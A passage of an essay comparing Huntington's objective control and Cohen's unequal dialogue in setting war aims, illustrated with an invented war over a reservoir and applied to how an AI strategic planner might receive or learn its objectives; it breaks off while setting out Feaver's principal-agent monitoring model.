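# Objective Control and Unequal Dialogue: How War Aims Are Set, and Which Model an AI Planner Should Fit

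## Two accounts of how a war gets its aims

Civil-military relations is the branch of political science that studies how a society and its government deal with their own armed forces. One of its oldest problems is how far elected leaders, who decide to go to war, should involve themselves in the work of the professional officers who know how to fight it. Most later writers argue about the answers given by two American scholars. Samuel Huntington held in 1957 that civilians should set the aims of a war and leave an autonomous military profession to pursue them, an arrangement he called objective control. Eliot Cohen replied in 2002 that the best wartime leaders questioned their generals' plans throughout the war, in what he called an unequal dialogue. Anyone who builds an AI system to plan the use of force now faces a similar question, because they must decide whether it will receive a finished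 aim or help its users arrive at one.

### The terms, in an invented war

Suppose that the capital of a country called Velden gets its water from a reservoir in a border valley. Troops from neighbouring Karst occupy the valley and close the pipeline, and Velden's cabinet decides to fight. Its war aim is the political condition it fights to bring about, which here is that water reaches the capital and Karst cannot cut it off again. The dam, the Karst artillery on the ridge and the railway that supplies it are military targets, which Velden's army may attack in pursuit of that aim. The Prussian theorist Clausewitz drew this distinction in *On War*, published unfinished in 1832, a year after his death. He separated the political object of a war from the object at which a commander directs the fighting, and thought the military object varied as much as the political one. For example, Velden's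 army may need to capture only the dam if the cabinet wants nothing more than to restore the water supply.

Strategy connects the two. Risa Brooks defines it in *Paradoxes of Professionalism* (2020) as the theory of how to use force to achieve political goals. Velden's theory might be that Karst will bargain once its losses from holding the valley outweigh the valley's value. The *JP 5-0 Executive Summary*, a digest of the American armed forces' manual on joint planning, describes a plan as turning a strategy's broad intent into operations. For Velden, that means deciding which brigades move, by which roads, and in which week.

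A military staff usually prepares several candidate plans for a decision, called courses of action. Velden's general brings the cabinet three. The army can retake the whole valley, with perhaps 6,000 dead and wounded. It can seize only the dam, with about 800 dead and wounded, and leave twenty villages under Karst's rule. Or the air force can bomb the railway until Karst signs a water treaty, which may take a year, while the capital relies on tanker trucks for water. All three fit the aim as the cabinet stated it, but no minister had needed to say whether the villages mattered until the general presented these options.

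Brooks reports that scholars usually take civilian control to mean that officers willingly defer to civilian officials in decisions about military affairs. She finds this definition too thin. A general who obeys every order but never mentions that the army could take the dam alone would meet it, even though his cabinet has little control. So Brooks adds that relations between the two sides should also help political leaders get what they want from the forces they command.

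### Huntington's model and Cohen's

Huntington wrote *The Soldier and the State* (1957) early in the Cold War, when the United States faced a threat with no end in sight. According to Classics of Strategy's essay on the book, he thought that American liberals distrusted soldiers, so the country all but abolished its forces when danger was low and, when danger was high, remade them in a liberal image until they lost their military character. He thought this might work for a short war but doubted that it could sustain a long contest with the Soviet Union. He proposed objective control as a way to have both strong forces and civilian control. Civilians decide policy and grand strategy but grant the officer corps autonomy in military matters, leaving it in charge of operations and tactics. In return, officers stay politically neutral and obey whoever legitimately governs.

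Cohen, a professor of strategic studies at Johns Hopkins University, wrote *Supreme Command* (2002) to challenge the popular form of this idea, which he named the normal theory. *Supreme Command in the 21st Century* (Cohen, 2002), an article based on the book, describes a theory in which political leaders set goals, supply resources, pick a commander and then step back, returning only to replace him if he fails. Cohen believed that Americans had come to accept this theory by misremembering Vietnam as a defeat caused by meddling politicians and the Gulf War of 1991 as a victory in which politicians wisely left the military alone. In a passage quoted in a review of *Supreme Command*, he wrote that the result was weaker civilian control and deeper mistrust between senior officers and politicians. In his alternative, the unequal dialogue, civilians and officers argue frankly in private about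 plans throughout a war, and civilians keep the final say. Much of the civilians' role is probing, which means persistently questioning a plan's assumptions, costs, alternatives and likely results.

Neither model has displaced the other. Brooks quotes Major General William Rapp, a former commandant of the US Army War College, who wrote in 2015 that soldiers "have been raised on Huntingtonian logic" since they were lieutenants. Yet Michèle Flournoy, a former under secretary of defense for policy, judged that "It's an Eliot Cohen world", according to Classics of Strategy's *Civil-Military Relations*, which doesn't make clear whether she meant that as praise or description. Small Wars Journal's *It's Time to Ditch Huntington* (2025) accuses Huntington of trying to separate military operations from their political nature, which suggests that officers still believe his theory.

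### Clausewitz on grammar and logic

Both camps cite Clausewitz for support, often using the same sentence. Late in *On War* he compares war to a language in which governments express their political thinking. The translation in Saunders (2020), *Logic and Grammar*, reads, "Its grammar, indeed, may be its own, but not its logic". Echevarria (2013), in *Does War Have its Own Logic After All?*, explains the logic as the "why" that gives the fighting its overall direction, and the grammar as the "how", the sum of the operational rules. He also points out that Clausewitz used the comparison only once in a very long book, so later readers have given it more weight than Clausewitz did.

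In Velden's war, the grammar includes the facts that troops attacking a ridge need a large advantage in guns, that a brigade eats so many tons a day, and that snow shuts the pass in November. These facts hold whatever the cabinet wants. But no one can determine from expertise about guns and snow whether twenty villages are worth another 5,200 casualties.

A follower of Huntington can start from the grammar of war. If fighting has its own rules, and armies that break them lose lives, it makes sense to let the people who have spent their careers on those rules apply them. Huntington's *The Soldier and the State* has a section on Clausewitz whose heading, in the table of contents at obalkyknih.cz, pairs the "autonomy" of war with its "subordination". Huntington left grand strategy with civilians. Helmuth von Moltke, who led the Prussian general staff in the wars that unified Germany, took autonomy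 much further. According to the account that Saunders cites, he held that policy must never interfere in the conduct of the war itself.

Cohen first argues that if a political purpose runs through the whole war, any act in it may help or harm that purpose, including acts that look technical. Where to place Velden's howitzers, for example, is a political question as well as a gunnery problem if the shells land on villagers whom the cabinet hopes to govern next year. Cohen quotes Clausewitz's claim that war is "in no sense autonomous" and takes it to mean that politics may touch any military action, however small.

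Clausewitz's text does not quite settle the question. At the end of the chapter, in the older translation on Bibliomania, he calls the conduct of war, "in its great features", policy itself, which "takes up the sword in place of the pen". This strongly supports Cohen, but the words "in its great features" leave room to argue that the small features belong to officers. In the passage Saunders quotes, the scholars Hew Strachan and Andreas Herberg-Rothe read Clausewitz in roughly this way, saying that policy shapes the plan but not the tactics that carry it out.

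On the same page, Clausewitz makes a less familiar remark that weakens the case for deferring to professionals simply because they are professionals. He denies that the monarchies revolutionary France surprised and beat had failed because they neglected to consult their military advisers. He argues that the advisers had learned an art of war that belonged to the same outdated politics, and could not have taught their governments anything better. A civilian who asks only for expert advice may therefore fail to correct his own errors, because the experts may share them.

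Grammar can also influence logic. Echevarria's evidence is the American experience of the Second World War. President Roosevelt defended unconditional surrender as a political aim at the Casablanca conference in January 1943, but the Allies later relaxed it for Italy and Japan, largely to reduce the likely military losses. Echevarria concludes that military imperatives in that war acted more like a rival logic than like rules of grammar. One can accept the evidence without accepting the conclusion, because political leaders still made the choice, and what they learned about those losses changed what they were willing to fight for. Clausewitz allowed for this. By Echevarria's own summary, he thought that policymakers could change a war's purposes while it was under way and decide when its harms outweighed its benefits. Saunders notes that he also wanted the commander-in-chief to sit in the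 cabinet so that ministers could fit policy to how war really works.

### Final say, inspection and the timing of aims

Arguments about the two models often conflate three questions: who has the final say, who may inspect the details, and whether the aims are complete before planning starts. General defenses of civilian control usually concern the final say, on which the two models differ little. Huntington wanted an officer corps that obeys. Cohen's statesmen tolerated and promoted officers who contradicted them, but the Ashbrook Center's *It is Always Right to Probe* describes the statesmen's final authority as "unambiguous and unquestioned".

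The agreement has one exception. In a passage that Brooks reproduces, Huntington wrote that professional standards justify disobedience when a statesman orders something "militarily absurd" in a strictly military matter with no political implications. Suppose a Velden minister orders the artillery to set up where its shells cannot reach the ridge. Huntington would let the gunners refuse, provided that the minister had no political reason for the order. How much this exception matters depends on how many wartime decisions are wholly free of politics. Cohen, who sees no principled boundary between civilian and military authority, would expect very few.

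The two accounts disagree about whether a minister should inspect operational details. Under objective control, a minister who asks why the second brigade takes the eastern road has intruded on the officers' domain. Cohen considers the question legitimate and thinks the minister should ask it if the answer could affect the outcome. He does not want the minister to choose the road, and Classics of Strategy reports him as conceding that a politician who tries to dictate military action is almost always foolish. But he insists that the whole field stay open to oversight, and that ministers use prudence to decide where to look. Critics who treat the unequal dialogue as a licence to micromanage confuse the right to ask questions with routinely giving orders.

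The timing of aims is the hardest of the three to attribute to either author. The normal theory needs complete aims, because a leader who intends to step back must first tell the commander everything the commander needs to know. Brooks finds the same sequence in objective control, with civilians formulating goals without considering the military means and then handing them over. She presents this as an implication of the model, which is a fair reading of a strict division of labour but not a quotation from Huntington.

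Cohen's position also takes some inference. In his 2002 article he defends the dialogue on the grounds that war is political throughout, that generals disagree with one another, and that officers who rose in peacetime may be unfit for war, which a leader can discover only by arguing with them. He does not say there that aims emerge from the questioning. Other writers supply that step. The Strategy Bridge's *Improving Advice and Earning Autonomy* (2017) argues that political leaders almost always need to know the costs, the risks and the chance of success before they can judge whether to use force "and to what end". If that is right, a cabinet that probes its general's plans will sometimes find that its aim was unfinished, as Velden's did when it saw what it would have to give up for the villages. So the models do differ about timing, though more in what each arrangement permits than in what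 the two men explicitly wrote. A dialogue that lasts the whole war gives leaders regular occasions to revise the aim, which they would hardly have if they spoke at the start and then withdrew.

Separating the questions also reveals some mixed cases that fit neither model well. A cabinet could check every road and battery without ever reconsidering what the war was for, or it could leave operations entirely to its officers and still change the aim each time a casualty report came in.

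### Why the builders of an AI planner face the same choice

An AI strategic planner is an AI system that proposes or compares ways of using force to reach political aims. The definition excludes software that routes supply trucks or identifies tanks in photographs, because those tasks don't require anyone to consider what a war is for.

Suppose Velden's cabinet has such a planner and types in the aim "restore the capital's water and keep it safe." Its builders may have designed it to treat that sentence as complete. It will then look for the course most likely to secure the water, and it may well rank the full offensive first, because holding the whole valley best protects the pipeline. The 6,000 casualties affect the ranking only if someone entered them as a harm to be weighed. The builders may instead have designed it to treat the sentence as a first, partial sign of what the cabinet wants.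 It would then set the three courses side by side, show that the choice between the dam and the valley depends on the villages, and present that choice to the ministers before recommending anything. Engineers have formal versions of both designs, a planner with a fixed objective and one that learns its objective from the people it serves.

The two machines differ in how much ministers can find out about a plan before they authorise it, and in whether anything prompts them to reconsider the aim. The cabinet can approve or reject the output of either machine, so a rule that a human must authorise every plan, however sensible, does not help the builders choose between them.

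An AI planner differs from an officer in ways that make the choice between the two accounts more pressing. A general who grew up in Velden knows without being told that no cabinet would drown its own villagers to clear out a garrison. A planner trained on human writing may be able to infer this too, but if its builders made it rank plans by water security alone, the inference will not change the ranking. Armies have also been able to leave the timing of aims to custom, and have managed for decades with officers and politicians holding different expectations. Software builders have less room to do so, because the program has to handle the cabinet's typed instruction in some definite way.

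## Objective control: autonomy in exchange for obedience

Objective control looks easy to write down as rules, because it assigns each wartime decision either to civilians or to officers. Huntington meant it to solve a problem that every state with an army has. An army strong enough to defeat foreign enemies could also overthrow its own government. He described two pressures behind this problem. The functional imperative is the need to meet outside threats, which pushes an army to become good at fighting. The societal imperative comes from the society's own laws and beliefs, which the army has to respect. *Military Officers as Neo-Classical Professionals* (Atkinson, 2023) recounts that the old American habit of keeping forces small except in a crisis stopped working once Soviet missiles could arrive within minutes. Huntington thought that making officership a true profession and leaving its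 members to practise it could satisfy both imperatives.

### From autonomy to obedience

The process starts when a government recognises a military sphere and stays out of it. *The Soldier and the State* lists an officer's duties as organising, equipping and training the force, planning its activities, and directing it in and out of combat. In Velden, army headquarters would set the standards for promotion and write the plan for the valley, and ministers would leave both alone.

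Officers can then spend their careers on what Huntington, borrowing a phrase from the political scientist Harold Lasswell, called "the management of violence". He distinguished this from violence itself: firing a rifle is a mechanical craft, but directing a rifle company takes judgement that officers learn partly from books and partly from practice. He estimated that officers spent about a third of their professional lives in formal schooling, probably a higher share than in any other profession. He thought a civilian might stand in for a junior officer for a short time, much as a layman can help a patient until the doctor comes, but that no such stand-in could run a modern operation.

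The expertise brings obligations. In Huntington's account, a profession serves society, and a doctor who uses medicine for antisocial purposes stops being a doctor. Professions also keep their members from claiming authority in fields outside their training, so Velden's general can claim authority on artillery but not on taxes. Military life adds its own habits, which Atkinson summarises as pessimism about human nature, a preference for the group over the individual, and deference to legitimate authority.

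Officers with this outlook should want little from politics except freedom to do their work. Huntington concluded that such a corps "stands ready to carry out the wishes of any civilian group" that legitimately holds power. The government gains an obedient army, which should also fight well because politicians have neither diluted its officers' training nor promoted them for their opinions.

The step from expertise to obedience is the weakest. Brooks points out that Huntington relied on sociologists of the 1950s, who saw professions as trustworthy and public-spirited. By the 1970s sociologists had noticed that professions also compete for influence and try to keep others out of their field. Doctors, for example, campaign on health policy without being thought less professional. So an officer corps given some autonomy might ask for more.

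Huntington's historical evidence has problems too. He believed the American army became professional in the decades after the Civil War because it lived apart from civilian society. Classics of Strategy describes how John Gates checked this against the army's own personnel reports for 1867 to 1897. In those years, 17 to 44 percent of the officers on duty in the army's commands served in its eastern department, the most settled part of the country. Many of the rest lived in or near cities such as Chicago and San Francisco. Since so many officers lived near civilians, isolation can't explain as much of the army's professionalization as Huntington thought.

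### Subjective control, the arrangement he rejected

Huntington called the opposite arrangement subjective control, in which politicians keep the army in line through constant involvement in its affairs. Lord (2015), in *On Military Professionalism and Civilian Control*, gives civilian militias as an example of forces that need subjective control because they have no professional ethic to restrain them.

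Suppose Velden's governing party gives command of the best brigades to its own supporters. The army will obey it for as long as it stays in office, but some brigades will have commanders chosen mainly for their loyalty. Huntington expected armies like this to lose battles. The next government will also inherit generals who owe their careers to its rivals. Under objective control, it would take over the same officers and could expect them to serve it as they had served the previous government.

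This is a good argument against packing an army with partisans, but a weaker one against civilians who ask about military plans. Cohen's alternative requires a minister to demand to know why an attack will cause 800 casualties, and the minister can do that without caring how the general votes. Huntington's two categories have no obvious place for that minister, who enters the military sphere but doesn't try to change the people in it.

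### What Huntington wrote about aims

Classics of Strategy treats Huntington's book as the source of the normal theory, and the two are clearly similar. But Huntington mainly wanted to explain how a society could produce a capable and obedient officer corps over decades, whereas the normal theory is advice to a leader during a war. Huntington's bargain does not suspend civilian authority over policy when war begins.

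Many officers have nonetheless taken something like that from him. Robert Williams, an Army historian writing in Small Wars Journal in February 2025, describes colleagues who believe they should have complete independence once fighting begins. The Ashbrook Center (2007) complains that others think the book gives them a right to insist that civilians take their advice. An officer who insists on this claims the autonomy Huntington offered without the obedience he required in exchange.

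The passages most relevant to the timing of aims, which Brooks quotes, are on pages 72 and 73 of Huntington's book. Huntington accepted there that the military and political spheres overlap. A commander may decide something on purely military grounds and discover only later that it has political implications. At that point, in Brooks's summary, he should stand aside and let political leaders decide. Huntington also wrote that an officer whose post requires decisions with both military and political elements should "formulate his military solution first and then alter it as needs be" after hearing his political advisers.

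Brooks uses this sentence to support her reading that the aims come first, but it doesn't quite support that. It puts a military solution first, then political advice, then a revised solution. It is also about how an officer should handle a mixed decision, which has little bearing on how a cabinet should choose a war aim. In these passages, military and political reasoning must stay separate, but there is no rule that the aims must be complete before planning starts.

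His later articles make such a rule look even less likely. In *Strategic Planning and the Political Process*, Huntington (1960) listed the common complaint that American decisions about military programmes were ad hoc and had no overall purpose, so he knew that planners were said to rarely receive a finished aim. In *Power, Expertise and the Military Profession* (1963), he wrote that the Cold War strategy of deterrence required new methods of civilian control and a new role for the military in making national policy.

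Still, Brooks has a point about how this would work in practice. If Velden's ministers and generals reason separately, the ministers learn what their aim in the valley will require only when a plan arrives. They may then change their minds, and Huntington's officers would obey. But the general has no reason to tell them early that everything depends on the twenty villages, because the villages' value is a political matter and he has learned to leave such matters to the ministers.

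### What the separation protects

The simplest benefit is that amateurs stay away from decisions they don't understand. A minister who reroutes a brigade from a map may not know that the other road floods, and may not know enough to ask. Lord adds that military skill depends on independent judgement, which no set of routines can replace. He cites a survey in which some junior Army officers said that micromanagement and their superiors' lack of trust undermined their status as professionals. An officer who has to seek approval for everything gets little practice in judging for himself.

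Neutral officers are also harder for a political party to use. Brooks describes how President Trump told an audience at MacDill Air Force Base in February 2017 that military voters had supported him. That July, at a naval ceremony, he called on military personnel to lobby Congress for his priorities. Officers who hold Huntington's ethic have a principled reason to stay out of such campaigns, whichever party runs them. Brooks wants to replace that ethic but still credits it with giving the American military a baseline of nonpartisanship.

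The division also assigns responsibility. Velden's cabinet answers to voters for choosing to fight over the valley, and its general answers to the cabinet for how the brigades crossed it. The same division can make advice more honest. After the failed Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, President Kennedy prepared notes for a talk with the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services. He wrote in the notes, which The Strategy Bridge reproduces, that he had many advisers on other factors, but that the chiefs were his "sole military voice" and he wanted to hear it unfiltered. A general who lowers his casualty estimate because he senses that ministers want an attack deprives them of information they can't get from anyone else.

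These advantages help explain why the theory has lasted. According to Classics of Strategy, the political scientist Peter Feaver, whose own theory treats officers as agents whom civilians must monitor, gives another reason: Huntington deduced his theory from the logic of democracy, while most of his critics did not.

### Brooks's three paradoxes

Brooks argues that the norms American officers learned from Huntington partly undermine what he meant them to achieve. She describes three paradoxes, which concern political activity, civilian control and strategic assessment.

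She complains that Huntington told officers to avoid politics without saying clearly what counts as political. His argument was also circular, because he treated abstention from politics as both a result of professionalism and the measure of it. An officer who considers himself professional can therefore conclude that nothing he does is political. Her main example is resignation in protest. A general who resigns just before an unpopular decision can turn the public against it and make it harder for the president to go ahead, even if the general was thinking only of his conscience. In surveys in the late 1990s, 28 percent of veterans who had served at high levels said an officer could properly leave the service in protest at an unwise request from a civilian leader. In 2013 the figure was 63 percent. Heidi Urben surveyed more than 4,000 serving Army officers and found that a quarter thought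 it appropriate for people on active duty to criticise elected officials in public, and a third wanted no limits on their own public political expression.

Saying nothing can have political effects too. If a president uses troops as a backdrop for a party speech, generals who keep quiet because they consider themselves apolitical may look like his supporters.

The survey figures fit more than one explanation. They show that many officers don't hold the apolitical norm, but not that the norm caused their behaviour. Huntington's influence on officers was already old in the 1990s, so on its own it can't explain a share that more than doubled in about fifteen years. A defender of Huntington could also say that the army had taught him badly. Brooks has a stronger case for the narrower claim that people with no definition of political behaviour will struggle to notice when they engage in it.

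Her paradox about civilian control rests on her view that obedience alone is not enough. Officers who regard autonomy as their right may obey every order and still resent questions as intrusions. In surveys from 1998 and 2009, majorities of officers thought that military leaders should insist on which units to send abroad. Huntington would have had them advise instead. In the 2009 survey, 55 percent also agreed that partisan politics often motivates civilians' orders to the military more than national security does.

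Civilians can adopt the same attitude. During his first term, Trump let commanders decide on more raids and air strikes without asking him, and he went months without speaking to his top commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan. In October 2017 the American command in Afghanistan began to keep casualty figures and measures of the Afghan security forces' performance secret. In April 2019 it stopped regularly assessing how much of each district's population the Taliban controlled. This left the public with much less information for judging whether the war was achieving anything, even though none of it involved disobedience.

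Huntington's share of the blame is uncertain. Brooks allows that Trump may have wanted to please soldiers who disliked oversight, or picked up the idea from the people around him. Trump also went further than Huntington, who wanted the president to keep responsibility for grand strategy. A president who does so has to check whether the raids serve it.

Brooks's remaining paradox is that officers can become excellent at fighting while their country gets worse at strategy, because the model makes strategy nobody's job. The Trebuchet's *Panel Remarks* makes the same criticism, that strategy "was left without a voice" in Huntington's division of labour. According to Brooks, generals who can't get the resources they asked for tend to either carry on with less or campaign for more. Neither response leads them to ask whether the aim is achievable. Public opinion strengthens the generals who campaign.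 In a 2013 survey, 83 percent of civilians agreed that a wartime president should basically follow the advice of the generals.

Her most direct evidence comes from her main case, the 2009 review of American strategy in Afghanistan. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the international force there, recalled telling his staff, "We are going to use the Sam Huntington model here." He is only one general, speaking ten years later, but he named the model without prompting from a critic and took it to mean that he and his staff were technicians in someone else's war.

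That attitude undermines the claim that separation makes responsibility clear. Officers can say they took every objective they were given, and politicians can say they followed military advice, but nobody has to explain why winning the battles didn't produce the political result.

### Who notices that a decision is political?

Kennedy's notes also contain the most common objection to objective control. He wrote that most national problems are "shot through with political, economic and psychological considerations as well as military". If so, there may be no stable way to divide the work.

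Huntington's rule for overlapping decisions does not remove the difficulty. An officer must stand aside when political implications become apparent, so he first has to notice them. Yet the scholar John Binkley, whom Brooks quotes, reads Huntington as requiring officers to keep political considerations out of their professional analysis. Velden's general might choose the eastern road because it is faster. It passes through a town whose mayor has been talking secretly to the cabinet about changing sides, and tanks in the main street would end the talks. If the general and the ministers both follow the rules, he considers only speed and sees nothing to refer to them, while they stay out of decisions about roads and never learn which one he chose.

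Where the line falls also depends on the kind of war. In a tank battle on open ground, an officer can make many decisions that no politician would care about. In a counterinsurgency, where an army tries to win a population away from rebels, even a patrol schedule can matter politically because it may determine which village chief survives the month.

Williams adds that an army with enough autonomy can define its own sphere. It chooses the missions it wants, builds expertise in them, and tests itself in exercises of its own design. It then treats good results as proof that it chose the right missions. He also attributes America's failure to win protracted wars since 1945 largely to the separation. This seems too strong, because Huntington's book appeared twelve years after 1945 and the failures had many other causes. His account of the exercises is more persuasive, and it gives civilians a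 reason to look at how an army prepares as well as how it fights.

Even with a perfectly clear line between political and military affairs, civilians would not know when to defer. Owens (2013), in *What Military Officers Need to Know about Civil-Military Relations*, lists cases in which senior officers were wrong about strictly military affairs. General George Marshall, whom Owens greatly admires, opposed arms shipments to Britain in 1940 and later argued for invading across the English Channel before the United States was ready. President Roosevelt disagreed both times, and Owens thinks Roosevelt turned out to be right.

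The Cold War, which Huntington had written the book about, was a larger test. He predicted that the United States could not build the forces it needed unless its liberal society became more conservative. Feaver replies, in Classics of Strategy's summary, that Americans became more individualistic, officers became more political, civilians habitually intruded on military matters, and the United States prevailed anyway. The country might have done better still under objective control, but it evidently did not need it to prevail.

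### Defences and repairs

Most of Huntington's defenders keep his emphasis on professionalism but loosen the separation. Lord concedes that American practice never completely matched the model, and he finds "the management of violence" both too general and too narrow as a description of what officers do. But he still considers the link between professionalism and healthy civil-military relations a "fundamental insight". Owens wants officers to be political enough to understand the government they serve, but never partisan. Brooks comes close to this position, so she disagrees with the moderate defenders mostly about how much of the result should still be called Huntington's.

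Atkinson, writing three years after Brooks, calls the model extraordinarily resilient and thinks it can accommodate insurgencies and global terrorism without much difficulty. He cites the political scientist Richard Betts, who finds Huntington's case against subjective control still persuasive in this century. One proposed repair would extend the officer's expertise to stability operations, the work of restoring order and services after a battle. This would help with the kind of war Brooks worries about, but it would also put officers in charge of captured towns, where they would have to make political decisions such as choosing a mayor. The boundary between military and political matters would then lose some of the clarity that made it attractive.

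Huntington still has serious readers. One of them reread his book in 2026 alongside Cohen's *Supreme Command*. In a comment on The Cove's *Soldier and State*, an Australian Army page about the book, this reader suggests that it endures because it addresses a "fundamentally unresolved problem". That is probably fair, though it is modest praise for a theory that claimed to resolve the problem.

Atkinson himself objects to the promise to serve any legitimate government. He thinks the model works well when statesmen know and serve the public good, and worst when they are "mad, or bad, or both", because officers who obey will then carry out their crimes. He would give officers a professional duty to disobey rulers who abuse the public's trust. The danger is real, but a general with that duty has to decide which governments deserve his obedience, and Huntington designed objective control so that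 no general would make that decision.

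## Unequal dialogue: civilian questioning of military plans

The minister who asks about casualties has no clear place in Huntington's scheme, but Cohen considers such questioning a large part of a wartime leader's job.

### How the dialogue works

The first questions can be very simple. In an interview with PBS NewsHour about his book, Cohen praised Lincoln for asking "What are we trying to do?" and "How are we going to do it?" Later questions need more preparation. A minister in Velden might ask how many guns Karst has on the ridge, how the staff knows, and which other plans it rejected before the meeting. A review of *Supreme Command* describes leaders who learned enough detail to ask hard, uncomfortable questions. They looked into some matters more closely than others, a practice Cohen calls "selective meddling".

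Officers owe the leader a candid answer, even when they think he is making a mistake. But Cohen expects them to show solidarity and obedience outside the room. He notes that American generals and admirals in the Second World War did not realise how much Britain's civilian and military leaders disagreed. Velden's general can therefore tell the cabinet, but not a newspaper, that taking only the dam is a bad idea.

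Officers also disagree with each other. Velden's air force commander may believe that bombing the railway will work, while the army's general is sure that it won't. A cabinet whose only rule is to trust its military advisers can't choose between them, so in Cohen's model the leader hears both and decides. Their arguments also help the leader judge the officers. Judging a general is harder than checking whether a surgeon is qualified, because victory or defeat doesn't reliably show whether a general is competent.

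The leader makes the final decision, but seldom by overruling anyone. Cohen found that the best wartime statesmen rarely gave their generals direct orders. A general who can't explain, when questioned, why his plan needs six brigades will probably write a better one without the cabinet having to reject the first.

### Why the normal theory seldom fits

Cohen says that politicians setting goals and then stepping back "almost never happens". His evidence is partly the long history of generals complaining about interference, since people would hardly keep asking politicians to step back if politicians usually did so. In Livy's history of Rome, a general about to leave for a war in Macedonia invites anyone with advice to come along, and tells the rest to confine their chatter to city matters. After the Kosovo war of 1999, an American senator was still urging civilians to outline the objectives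 and let commanders design the strategy.

Cohen's deeper reason for civilian questioning, which he takes from Clausewitz, is that even small military details can be political. Churchill, for instance, had to help decide whether transatlantic convoys should sail two knots faster, which made them safer but excluded slower ships. If planners decide on their own how many losses the public will accept, they make a choice that they are not especially qualified to make and are not ultimately responsible for.

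Even the Gulf War of 1991, the favourite example of the normal theory's admirers, doesn't fit the theory well. Civilians compelled the American command to divert forces to hunt mobile missile launchers. They did stay out of the armistice negotiations, and Cohen thinks the consequences were deplorable.

The complaints show only that politicians do interfere. To argue that they should, Cohen relies mainly on four statesmen who won their wars (Lincoln, Clemenceau, Churchill and Ben-Gurion). A sceptic can object that he chose only great leaders.

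### Probing, bullying and dictating

Cohen doesn't want civilians to write the plans. According to an essay from the Hoover Institution, he rejects two alternatives to the dialogue, one in which officers simply execute a strategy that civilians have set and one in which civilians largely leave strategy to officers. A minister who dictates the second brigade's route also loses information, because the general no longer has to explain why he preferred another one.

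Bullying is harder to separate from probing, since Cohen lists bullying, nagging and harassing among the things his model statesmen did to their subordinates. How a minister treats officers who argue back is a better test than his tone. Cohen (2014) traces Churchill's uneasy relationship with his generals largely to his willingness to pick commanders who disagreed with him, often violently. Other officers learn that they can disagree safely if a minister shouts at a general but later promotes him. If he dismisses the general over an accurate but unwelcome casualty estimate, they learn to give lower estimates.

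The test doesn't protect officers who take their disagreements with civilian leaders public. In 2010 President Obama removed General McChrystal after a magazine printed disrespectful remarks that he and his staff had made in front of its reporter. Cohen told The American Interest that much of what McChrystal said was true and that Obama had to relieve him anyway. He added that civilians should neither be "morbidly suspicious" of the military nor put it on a pedestal.

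Some critics thought Cohen's book would encourage the suspicious kind of questioning. Before the invasion of Iraq, a hostile review in The Globalist reported that Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld and his deputies had apparently used its arguments to discredit career officers who opposed bold plans. The review cites unnamed Pentagon sources, so the charge is hard to check. But Owens (2003), who approved of Rumsfeld's assertiveness, wrote in *Civilian Rumsfeld* that officers believed the secretary wanted "yes-men" around him, and called this a recipe for disaster. Cohen's model requires civilian leaders to question officers and to let them answer candidly, so a secretary who punishes their answers is following only half of it.

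### From questioning a plan to revising the aim

Most of Cohen's argument is about how civilian questioning leads to better plans and commanders. The claim that questioning also changes a leader's aims needs further argument.

A government will accept only so much loss and expense to achieve any political condition. Before it has a plan, it can only guess how much a war would involve. By questioning the plan, it replaces some of these guesses with estimates of losses, expense, risk and feasibility. It may then decide to seek less than it first asked for, to seek more, or not to fight at all.

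Suppose a minister in Velden asks why retaking the whole valley would cause 6,000 casualties. The general answers that about 3,500 of them would come at the northern end, where four villages lie below a fortified pass. The army could hold the dam and the other sixteen villages without taking the northern end. Although the minister asked only about the casualty figure, the cabinet now has a fourth course of action, with about 2,500 casualties, and a version of its aim that nobody had stated before.

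Military habits can prevent this. Connelly (2010), a historian and former officer at the US Army's staff college, observes in *The Unequal Professional Dialogue* that officers normally treat the objectives they receive as fixed and argue only about how to reach them. But strategy has to balance ends against means, so somebody must ask whether the ends are suitable and the means are sufficient. Connelly concludes that subordinates must sometimes challenge the value of an objective.

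He gives two examples of how hard this is. In 1954 General René Cogny, a French commander in Vietnam, began to doubt the operation at Dien Bien Phu, which he had originally proposed. His staff wrote a blunt analysis, but Cogny sent his superior a more equivocal memorandum, and the operation went ahead and failed. Before the invasion of Iraq, Colin Powell, a retired general who was then secretary of state, spent more than two hours urging caution on President Bush. By the journalist Bob Woodward's account, Powell never told Bush not to invade, and Bush thought they were discussing tactics. Powell later remembered trying to talk him out of the war. Either way, Bush seems to have left without realising that his aim was in question.

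Connelly's longest example, the "surge" of American troops to Iraq in 2007, offers more limited support for the claim about aims. In 2006 the national security adviser, Stephen Hadley, sent military leaders a long list of questions about their assumptions. The review that followed made protecting the population the mission, in place of training Iraqi forces to take over. That December the Joint Chiefs warned Bush that the five extra brigades were the country's strategic reserve, and the Army's chief of staff suggested that sending them might break the force. When Bush asked whether a humiliating defeat would be more likely to break it, the chiefs acknowledged that defeat would do more damage.

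The questions changed the mission but not the war aim. Bush still wanted to avoid defeat in Iraq, and the exchange gave him another reason to do what that required. Velden's cabinet likewise wanted water before it had asked the general anything. Leaders therefore have an aim, usually a vague one, before they question plans. By questioning the plans, they find out what the aim includes and whether they still want it given what it would require.

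This also gives influence to whoever supplies the estimates. If Velden's general wants the full offensive, he can say that taking only the dam would cause 3,000 casualties instead of 800, and the cabinet may enlarge its aim because of a number he made up.

### Feaver's monitoring game

In *Armed Servants* (2003), Feaver uses agency theory to treat civilians as the principal, who delegates a task, and the military as the agent, who carries it out and often has better information. *Agency Theory*, a paper on whether the model suits African democracies, compares officers to car mechanics. A driver who can't diagnose the fault depends on the mechanic's advice, and the mechanic earns more from a bigger repair.

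In Feaver's terms, officers work when they diligently pursue what civilians want, and shirk when they pursue something else. A general who stays up all night preparing the valley offensive after the cabinet has chosen the dam is therefore shirking, despite his effort. Sulmasy and Yoo (2007), in *Challenges to Civilian Control of the Military*, add that officers can leak plans, delay orders or overstate the resources an operation needs. Officers care about honour, though, which makes them less inclined to do these things.

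Civilians first choose how intrusively to monitor. Officers then decide whether to work or shirk, based on whether they expect civilians to catch and punish them. Sulmasy and Yoo state the officers' rule in words, which amounts to this:

*Officers work if G < d × p × C.*

G is what the military gains by shirking instead of working, d is the chance that civilians detect it, p is the chance that civilians then punish it, and C is how much the punishment hurts.

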